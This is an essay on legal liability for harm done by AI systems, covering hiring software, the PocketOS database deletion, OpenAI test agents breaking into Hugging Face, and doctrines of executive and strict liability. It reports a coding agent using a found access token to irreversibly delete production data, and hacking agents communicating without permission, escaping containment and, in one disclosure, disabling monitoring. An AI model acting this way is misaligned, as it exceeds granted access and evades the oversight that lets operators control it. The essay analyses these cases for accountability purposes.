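Not every vendor is an agent. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out workers over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet software has taken no part in the choice. The case is less clear when a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. The chatbot chooses the applicants, but its developer never agreed to screen them.

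Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had not alleged facts suggesting intent. She let him pursue disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whatever the intent. Her ruling did not excuse the employers, who cannot avoid discrimination law by outsourcing the work. Connecticut has since made this explicit for AI. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that employers there have been unable to use AI as a defence to discrimination claims since 1 October 2026.

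More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of Mobley's case. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's attempt in November to break up the group. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applicants for most jobs get rejection or silence, so the similar outcomes do not show whether the software made rejection more likely. Lin will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027.

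### When a human check is real

Workday also says that recruiters and hiring managers at each employer decide whom to reject. UnitedHealth says something similar about its human reviewers. This defence shifts responsibility from the software's maker to the person using it, who sometimes had very little control.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article. A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the passengers. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it.

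The usual example is the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but decided there was no basis for charging the company. The driver was partly to blame, since she had been streaming a television programme instead of watching the road, but punishing only her put too little of the blame on Uber. The company had designed a job in which one person had to stay alert for hours while a car drove itself. It had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

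Most human checks on AI are routine, such as a bank clerk looking at a score and clicking "approve". Ben Green reviewed policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and found that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He argued that the policies can make a poor system look legitimate and help the institution that bought it avoid blame.

Artificial Impact suggests four conditions for human review to be a real check on an AI system. The reviewer must understand how the system tends to fail, have time to review a decision before it takes effect, be able to see the reasons for it, and have the authority to overrule it. The EU's AI Act sets a similar standard for high-risk systems, requiring overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority. This standard does not mention time, which a business trying to cut costs is especially likely to withhold,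 but the requirement to give overseers the "necessary support" might cover it.

The newsletter also recommends looking at how often reviewers overrule the system, and treats a rate of 0.1% as proof that nobody is checking. Such a low rate does not prove this, because a perfect reviewer would overrule the system that often if it were wrong once in a thousand cases. A business can learn more by inserting mistakes and counting how many its reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners this way, by adding fake images of weapons to the X-rays.

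People with the authority to overrule a system can still make bad decisions if their incentives are wrong. Zillow, an American property company, bought houses at prices based partly on an algorithm. Its staff overrode cautious estimates to meet growth targets, and the home-buying business lost about $881 million in 2021.

An employee who makes a careless mistake usually loses their job at most, while the employer pays the victim. In principle, the employer may be able to recover the money from the employee. The House of Lords allowed this in *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), after a lorry driver reversed into his own father at work and the employer's insurer paid. The decision was so unpopular that British insurers agreed not to bring such claims except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. Their reluctance makes even more sense when the employee's mistake was to trust software the employer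 told them to use.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its main database on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test version of the system. When its login details did not work, it searched for others and found an access token, a kind of long password, in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, in nine seconds. The volume held both the live customer data and the backups.

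The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data.

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken. This "confession", which newspapers liked, is poor evidence of why the agent acted, since a model can write a plausible account of its behaviour without reliable access to the causes. The main rule it quoted covered only destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, though a sensible engineer would have understood that deleting a database was worse.

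Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had been handed. "Handed" overstates what PocketOS did, which was to leave the token within reach. A homeowner who leaves a car key in a kitchen drawer while a plumber is working has likewise been unwise, but the plumber still has no business driving the car.

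Each of the four companies could have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

| Company | What it could have done | What it could say in reply |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, which used the agent | Keep the token where the agent could not read it, and keep a recent backup with another provider | It did not know that the token could delete data |
| Cursor, which made the coding tool | Require a person's approval before the agent uses a token from an unrelated file | Constant requests for approval would make the tool tiresome, and users would click through them |
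| Anthropic, which developed the model | Train the model to ask before doing something irreversible or using a password nobody gave it for the task | It did not control the token, the tool or the backups |
| Railway, which stored the data | Delay every deletion by 48 hours | The request carried a valid token, and customers' automated scripts expect immediate results |

Railway's precaution looks the easiest to take. Its website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but deletion commands sent directly by software took effect immediately. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company now delays those commands too. The delay would have helped just as much if a tired human engineer had sent the command.

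Crane and Railway disagree about whether less powerful tokens were available. Crane, who created the token to manage web addresses, says that every Railway token had complete power. Abdelwahab responds that narrower ones existed, but admits that Railway did not make the choice obvious. Most of those narrower tokens limited which projects a token could reach but not what it could do there, so a token for managing the live site's web addresses might still have been able to delete the site's data.

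Crane blames Cursor and Railway, including for how Railway stored backups. His criticisms are mostly fair, but they do little to excuse PocketOS to the car-rental firms that paid it to look after their bookings. Those firms had no say in its choice of coding tool or cloud provider. PocketOS should answer to them first, and then try to recover what it can from its suppliers.

### What a vendor contract can shift

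How much a business recovers from its suppliers depends largely on its contracts. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to the fees the customer paid over some period, often a year, and exclude losses such as missed sales. A contract may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one side to cover the other's losses if a third party sues.

Suppose the garden-centre chain pays $500 a month for its chatbot, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees. If the chain has to pay the fish farmer $80,000 for the dead trout, it can recover at most $6,000 from the vendor. The chain must cover the other $74,000, even if the vendor's mistake caused the bad advice. A large retailer might negotiate a higher limit, but a small business usually has to accept the standard terms.

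None of this reduces what the farmer can claim, because the farmer never agreed to the contract. In PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz say that such arrangements "do not bind consumers or regulators" and that courts may be sceptical of a company that disclaims responsibility for an agent it designed or controlled.

The chain's customers, by contrast, may have accepted its terms when they used the website. Air Canada might have had a better defence if it had produced its contract. But consumer law often overrides unfair terms, and in Britain a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

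Insurance can cover some of the losses a business fails to recover. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London now cover chatbot errors. Artificial Impact reports that insurers in this market want to know who is in charge of each system and how the business monitors it, so a business may have to supervise its chatbot properly before it can buy insurance.

An indemnity protects a business only as far as the company that gave it can pay. If the garden-centre chain promised to cover the vendor's losses and then goes bankrupt, the farmer can still sue the vendor for its own carelessness. The vendor would have to pay any award itself and might recover little or nothing from the chain.

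## Executives and the failure to supervise

After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the safety driver but none of the managers who had decided that one person could watch the road alone. Critics of AI companies want blame to reach the people at the top. Their argument goes like this:

1. Executives decide how fast a company builds its AI systems and how closely its staff watch them.
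2. The executives knew that the systems could do serious harm.
3. They could have required more supervision.
4. So they share the blame for what followed.

The argument also depends on the premise that better supervision would probably have prevented the harm, and on evidence about particular people. A court can find a company careless by adding together what a dozen employees did, but a chief executive is to blame only for what he or she decided, ignored or failed to ask.

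### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and they reached five customer datasets.

Nobody had told the agents to do this, so the case against the executives depends on what the company knew and who was watching them. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the June alert comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

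| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents sent one another messages and reached the internet, both without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal system | The security team repaired it, and evaluations resumed |
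| From 10 July | Agents got into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face made the attack public | It did not yet connect the attack with its agents |
| 19–20 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | It investigated and made the connection |
| 21 July | | It told Hugging Face and the public |

An internal team saw early signs about six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day and quoted by Axios, uses "could have" instead. Saying "should have" comes close to admitting carelessness, while saying "could have" concedes much less, because almost any warning could have prompted action.

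OpenAI had software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags misbehaviour. It ran the software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests, where it had also reduced the agents' usual safeguards. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This supports the missing premise, but OpenAI has since improved the software to catch this kind of behaviour, so the version it had in July might have done worse.

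Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said constantly monitoring agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, also reports that OpenAI later searched more than 7 billion logs, using computing power worth an estimated $4 million to $15 million. Delangue is hardly neutral, but OpenAI had records it could have checked sooner.

OpenAI discovered its own role partly by accident. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. According to California's later lawsuit, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. California alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs.

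OpenAI acted quickly once it knew. It told Hugging Face within about a day, whereas it took four weeks to write to Services Australia after documenting the Medicare breach. By 28 July it had found four other services that its agents had breached. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters there could be more.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026) but did not sue. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, a sensible choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry (Slabe, *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, 2026). As a result, no lawsuit by the victim will force OpenAI's executives to testify.

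The first and third premises are easy to establish. OpenAI has since paused some training, required monitoring for hacking tests like these, and written clearer rules on who can stop a run. Its leaders could have done all of this in May. They also knew the general danger, because the tests were meant to measure how well the agents could hack.

Nobody has publicly shown what Altman or any other named executive knew about the early warnings. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. This does little to excuse senior management, whose job includes making sure what one team sees in May reaches the people handling an emergency in July.

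### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it kept its experiments under strict control. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights that a whole community shares. He says the danger extends to any computer or network connected to the internet.

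Bonta wants court orders that make OpenAI stop these practices and remove the danger. He also wants the company to return money it obtained improperly, surrender profits from the alleged violations, and pay $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, but courts can count each misleading statement to a consumer as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

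The figure of 80 comes from Bonta's investigation. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that 15 other states had jointly demanded more openness about the attack.

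OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the company's list of its actions since July, which include publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one and notifying affected organisations. The statement does not explain the difference between 80 and 27.

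Pusateri is right that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. As with the tugs that had no radios, the fact that other companies have the same problem does not excuse carelessness. But it does make it harder to blame the attack on what Bonta calls "an internal culture" at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Either OpenAI's rivals have a similar culture, or the attack happened partly because agents like these are hard to contain.

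"Entirely foreseeable" describes the general danger better than the attack itself. OpenAI had weeks of evidence that its agents were getting around restrictions. But it had also tested the environment meant to contain them, and a coordinated attack on another company by hundreds of agents was much harder to foresee than one agent looking up an answer online. Bonta may not need to prove that the attack was foreseeable, since the claim about misleading statements depends mainly on what OpenAI told the public and whether it was true.

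Bonta did not name any executive, although a complaint about company culture is really a complaint about management. He sued two OpenAI entities and 100 unnamed "Does", placeholders that plaintiffs in California routinely use so they can add defendants later.

### Treating an agent as an employee

Vicarious liability would be a strong way to hold companies responsible for harm done by their AI agents if courts treated the agents as employees. An employer must usually pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it told them not to. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus, against the company's written instructions. The company was still liable because he was doing its business at the time.

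American courts have sometimes gone further. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken sailor returned to his Coast Guard ship, which was in a floating dry dock, and opened valves on the dock, partly sinking it. A federal appeals court made the government pay even though he was not trying to help the Coast Guard, because it was unsurprising that a sailor on leave would get drunk and damage things near his ship. By the same reasoning, a company that runs thousands of hacking agents could hardly claim that hacking was unrelated to its business.

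But, as Weil noted, a model is not legally an employee. Vicarious liability also normally requires the employee to have committed a wrong, and a program cannot commit one because it has no legal duties.

One way around the problem is to set the agent aside and hold its principal responsible, meaning the person or company on whose behalf it acts. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* cites two law professors, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue for this. The society calls the principle "not in serious dispute", which is too confident. It relies partly on the Workday lawsuit, but the judge there treated Workday itself, rather than its software, as the employers' agent.

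Mihailis Diamantis, another law professor, would change the rule directly. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, courts would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as they treat an employee's conduct. Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser, admires the idea but has three objections to using it in criminal law. It would ignore how good the company's safeguards were, it would need a pattern of harmful conduct from which to infer a guilty mind, and prosecutors would still have to fit an AI system's behaviour to the definition of an existing crime.

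Slabe's objection about safeguards is weaker in a civil case. A bus company must pay for its driver's crash no matter how well it trained him, and few people think that having to pay makes the company a criminal.

Even if courts adopted Diamantis's rule, it would apply to OpenAI and not to Altman. Vicarious liability falls on the employer, and a chief executive is legally another employee. The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), after a salesman at a property firm allegedly kept a mixed-race couple from buying a house. The firm could be vicariously liable for discrimination, but owning and running it was not enough to make its president vicariously liable too.

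### Negligent supervision

Negligent supervision is a claim about the employer's own carelessness. If two customers tell a removal firm that one of its workers steals, and the firm sends him to a third house without telling anyone, the third customer can sue the firm for failing to supervise him, whether or not stealing was part of his job.

Someone harmed by an AI agent would not need this special doctrine, because carelessly supervising a dangerous tool is ordinary negligence. The removal case is still useful because it draws attention to what warnings the employer had and what it did about them. At OpenAI, the equivalent of the customers' complaints was the activity a team saw in May and the alert on 27 June.

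This claim, too, is normally against the company. An executive is personally liable only if they took part in the carelessness. California's Supreme Court explained the rule in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, the owner of a flat had put up extra outdoor lights, and the directors of her residents' association ordered her to remove them. She disconnected them, which left the outside of her home dark, and that night an intruder raped and robbed her. The court let her sue the directors individually as well as the association, because she alleged that they knew about the danger and had personally made it worse.

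Under that rule, an executive who heard that agents were escaping and told staff to continue the tests could face a personal claim. An executive whose subordinates never passed on the warning probably could not, unless there was evidence that he or she should have known. Hugging Face would also have to overcome courts' usual reluctance to compensate purely economic losses.

### The directors' duty of oversight

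Shareholders can sue executives on a different basis. Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a private lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, lists both OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its main business as Delaware corporations. Delaware law therefore determines what their directors and officers owe them, including a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up systems that report serious risks and to pay attention to those reports.

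The duty to supervise comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996. Caremark, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to resolve allegations that it paid doctors for referring patients. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that news of such problems reaches them. But he thought only a "sustained or systematic failure" would make them liable, and he approved a settlement under which they paid nothing.

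Courts usually dismissed shareholders' claims that directors had failed to supervise a company at an early stage until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Three people had died after eating listeria-contaminated products made by Blue Bell, an ice-cream company. Managers had received worrying test results but had no regular procedure for telling the board, and the board's minutes showed little sign that it discussed food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders' case continue, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream and that the board had made no real effort to monitor it.

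Keeping agents under control is arguably as important to an AI company as food safety was to Blue Bell. The signs that OpenAI's team saw in May resemble Blue Bell's test results because, in both cases, the people who needed the information did not have it. But OpenAI's board created a safety committee in 2024, while Blue Bell's had none, so shareholders would probably have to show that OpenAI's directors knew about warnings and consciously ignored them.

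A 2023 decision about McDonald's extended the duty to supervise from directors to officers, who run the company day to day. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the global head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must look out for serious problems in their own areas and report them upwards. A head of security would therefore have to act on security warnings, while a chief executive's area is the whole company.

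The duty has two limits that matter for Hugging Face. First, it mainly concerns companies that break the law. In 2022 the Delaware court dismissed a claim against directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach thousands of its customers. The responsible committee had not reported to the board on cybersecurity for more than two years, but the company had not broken any specific law. OpenAI's directors could also argue that their company broke no law, since hacking law requires intent.

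The second limit is that directors owe the duty to their own company, so any damages would go to OpenAI. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked, would receive nothing from a successful claim and might end up worse off than OpenAI's shareholders.

### Convicting an officer who did not know

Under a few American laws, prosecutors can convict an executive without showing that the executive took part in an offence or knew about it. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that shipped mislabelled and under-strength medicine. In 1943 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. It reasoned that Congress could put the burden on people with a "responsible share" in the business, who could protect the public better than customers could.

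The Court explained the responsible corporate officer doctrine more fully in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him. Two months later, they found evidence of rodents again. Park said he had delegated the problem to people he trusted. The Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An officer can avoid conviction only by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

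Park's fines came to $250, but people can go to prison under the doctrine. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two executives of an egg company whose products had spread salmonella.

Park is a useful comparison for Altman. As Acme's president, Park could not inspect every warehouse, but after the letter he knew that his usual arrangements were failing. Altman has known since July 2026 that OpenAI's arrangements for containing agents failed. If another set of agents attacks a company because nobody was monitoring them, Altman will be in much the same position as Park after the second inspection. Nobody has produced an equivalent letter to Altman from before the Hugging Face attack.

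At present, none of this would help a prosecutor charge Altman over hacking. The doctrine applies mainly to laws on food, drugs and pollution, and the hacking statute requires intentional access. The AI Agent Accountability Act would partly change that by allowing a developer to be held criminally liable for dangers it should have known about.

### Calls to prosecute, and the suits against Altman

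Slabe argues that a criminal conviction publicly condemns the conduct, whereas paying damages moves money between two parties without marking what happened as wrong. He proposes a corporate offence modelled on a 2023 British law under which a large organisation can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud. The prosecution would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system, including for internal use, and that the system caused harm above a certain threshold. The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions.

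The proposal would suit the Hugging Face case well. Prosecutors would not have to find an employee with a guilty mind, and OpenAI, which has the records, would have to explain why it did not monitor the tests. But no executive would go to prison under the proposal, and a company can treat a fine as a business expense.

Tsetis (2026) argues in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* that executives should face personal legal consequences when they knowingly put the public at risk. *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (Common Dreams, 2026) asks whether AI executives would strengthen their safeguards if they faced prosecution whenever a system they created broke the law.

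Prosecuting executives whenever a system breaks the law would punish careful managers for bad luck. Prosecuting them only if they knew about the danger would be fairer, but could reward those who avoid asking questions. Laws on workplace deaths offer a compromise. Slabe helped to introduce Australian offences that can send a company's officers to prison for up to 25 years if negligence kills a worker. A similar rule for AI could apply to executives who failed to act on clear warnings, even if they did not know what the next accident would be.

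Companies usually insure their directors and officers against legal claims, so an executive who loses a lawsuit may pay little or nothing. This is part of the case for criminal punishment, since an executive would have to serve a prison sentence personally. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed rising costs for this insurance in the filing for its planned stock-market listing. The increase may reflect insurers' worries about AI, but companies also tend to pay more when they go public because they gain many new shareholders who might sue.

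Altman already faces personal claims, though not over Hugging Face. NBC Palm Springs' *State of Florida Files Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Florida wants to hold him personally liable for damage to its residents from ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and Altman, according to The Capitol Forum's *It’s Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*.

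Deception may be easier to prove against a chief executive than poor supervision. If Altman told the public that a product was safe while knowing otherwise, he did it himself, and Florida does not have to show that he should have stopped someone else. To prove its allegation that he ignored safety warnings, the state will need evidence that he received them. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* refers to "internal and external" warnings. The external ones were often public, so he could hardly deny knowing about those.

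The argument about supervision applies to Dario Amodei too. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three earlier intrusions it had not noticed. It said the test environments had not been sealed "due to a misunderstanding". Checking that a test environment is sealed is a basic part of supervising it, so Amodei should answer for the failure to check. He deserves some credit for the review, since without it the public might never have learned about the intrusions.

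### What a chief executive can be expected to know

Nobody running a company of thousands of people can read every security alert, so it would be unreasonable to blame Altman just because on-call staff made a poor decision on 27 June. But a chief executive does not need technical detail to ask whether anybody is watching when the company removes the safeguards from the models that are best at hacking. If Altman never asked, he can fairly be blamed for that, but if he asked and his staff wrongly assured him that someone was watching, most of the blame moves to them.

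The law of oversight makes a similar distinction. Directors can be excused for not knowing about a particular danger if they had a decent system for finding out. Blue Bell's directors faced possible liability because they did not have one.

A more practical objection is that removing one person may leave the cause in place. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Rethink Responsibility in the Age of AI* gives Boeing as an example. Two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and the company dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. His successor promised a better culture, but in 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and the successor left as well.

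The article argues for the approach of airlines such as Air France and KLM, which convene panels to learn from failures instead of looking for someone to blame. A junior engineer who fears dismissal is less likely to admit having ignored an alert. A panel of this kind could have been useful at OpenAI, where at least three groups each saw part of the problem.

But Boeing is weak evidence against punishing executives, because Muilenburg was not punished much. He left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. Shareholders also sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The case shows that replacing a chief executive does not by itself fix a factory, but it is little evidence of what Boeing's leaders would have done if they had expected to go to prison. Aviation's no-blame reviews also have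 limits, since European rules do not protect people who are grossly negligent or deliberately break the rules.

The fear that liability will discourage disclosure is more serious. OpenAI published an unusually frank account of the attack, including its agents' private reasoning and its own staff's mistakes. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta's complaint cites later OpenAI disclosures, including one that its internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. Company lawyers will notice that, and they will be even more cautious if the executive who approves the next report could go to prison because of it.

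Personal liability can also encourage executives to report problems if it punishes concealment. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing federal regulators by hiding a data breach that affected 57 million people. The charges did not concern the breach itself. To encourage prompt reporting, legislators could punish hiding an incident more severely than having one, and reduce penalties for companies that come forward. These incentives matter because the law may not otherwise require companies to report. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena's analysis that new state AI laws arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack.

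### Safety teams and outside auditors

The "layers of controls and audits" in the White House commitment that Roll Call reported are meant to make AI companies supervise themselves more closely. They could include an internal safety team and outside auditors.

A safety team might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI team had already seen agents misbehaving in May, but the company lacked a reliable way to turn that observation into a decision. A safety team would be more useful if it could stop a test itself and report directly to the board.

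Auditors could change more, because they would make it harder for executives to say they did not know. If an auditor writes to tell a chief executive that nobody is monitoring the company's hacking tests, that letter is similar to the one Park received about rats. Shareholders could use the auditor's letter to show that the directors consciously ignored a warning, and a victim could use it to prove carelessness.

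A favourable audit would have the opposite effect. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care, so a company could cite a clean report in its directors' defence. The quality of the audit therefore matters. If California is right that OpenAI broke its own policies, an auditor would have found little wrong by reading only the policies, but might have discovered the violations in an afternoon by asking for the monitoring records of ten recent tests. Auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may hesitate to ask for those records.

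Congress could go further than a moral commitment by adapting its rules on company accounts to AI safety. Since 2002 the chief executives of listed American companies have had to personally certify their companies' financial reports, and can face up to 20 years in prison for wilfully signing a false one. A similar certificate for safety controls would force an AI company's chief executive to find out, before signing, whether anyone was watching the agents.

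## Liability without fault

Most claims against AI companies and their executives depend on proving that somebody was careless or ignored a warning. Under strict liability, a party that the law names in advance would pay for the harm no matter how careful it had been.

The law already imposes liability without fault for some activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a person hit by rubble from someone else's dynamite and a person whose hand is bitten off by a neighbour's pet tiger. Both can claim compensation even if the dynamite user or the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions, because blasting and keeping tigers are uncommon activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful. Weil wants the law to treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way.

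Part of the appeal of strict liability is fairness. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) describes adopting it as moving risk from society to the companies that hope to earn vast revenues from AI. The separate economic case would apply even if AI companies were poor.

### The cheapest way to avoid harm

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way is to make the "cheapest cost avoider" pay, the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose a developer could stop its agents from using stolen passwords for $1 million, while the banks would need $20 million of defences for the same result. The developer will spend the $1 million if it has to pay for the thefts, but if the banks have to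 pay, either they will spend $20 million or the thefts will continue.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that a court should ask only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on that comparison. The court then does not need to decide which precautions were reasonable. With AI agents, the best-placed party is usually the developer, which has the test records and can change the model for everyone. It is not always the developer, though, because a hospital that connects an agent to its drug cabinets may know far more about what could go wrong there.

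### The harm left after reasonable care

In the reasonable-care example, a safeguard costing $2 million a year cut an agent's yearly chance of causing a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.4%. The remaining expected loss is $2 million a year, which victims bear under negligence and the developer bears under strict liability.

So far the choice of rule affects only who pays. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980 that it can also affect how much people engage in a risky activity. Suppose the agent earns its developer $3.5 million a year before subtracting the costs of the safeguard and any accidents.

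- **Under negligence**, the developer pays $2 million for the safeguard and keeps $1.5 million, so it releases the agent.
- **Under strict liability**, it also pays $2 million a year on average to victims. It would lose $500,000 a year, so it keeps the agent off the market.

If nobody else gains from the agent, keeping it off the market is the right result, because the agent costs $4 million a year and is worth $3.5 million.

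Ramakrishnan illustrates the same point with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile puts pedestrians at risk, but hardly any judge would let a jury call the driver careless for choosing that route. A driver who had to pay for every injury they caused would take the long way only if the view was worth the added danger.

Weil argues that negligence is unsuitable for advanced AI because some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a precaution the developer left out. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming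 that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

Ramakrishnan is right about reckless releases, but that argument does not help the victims of a reasonable one. If an agent's benefits far outweigh the harm it does, releasing it is not careless, and a court applying negligence law will leave the victims to bear the remaining losses.

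Strict liability would also stop developers from skipping a worthwhile safeguard just because it would prevent fewer than half of disasters. The victim would need to prove only that the agent caused the loss.

### When the damage is more than the company owns

A company cannot pay more than it has. If it owns less than $1 trillion, it loses everything whether its model does $1 trillion of damage or $5 trillion, so the threat of liability gives it no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

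Ramakrishnan gives an example with smaller figures, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion and can choose between three levels of safety. The last two columns follow from those figures.

| Safety regime | Yearly cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
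| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society. But under strict liability it costs the developer $205 million in total, compared with $75 million for the advanced regime and $60 million for the basic one, so a developer that considers only its own money will choose the basic regime.

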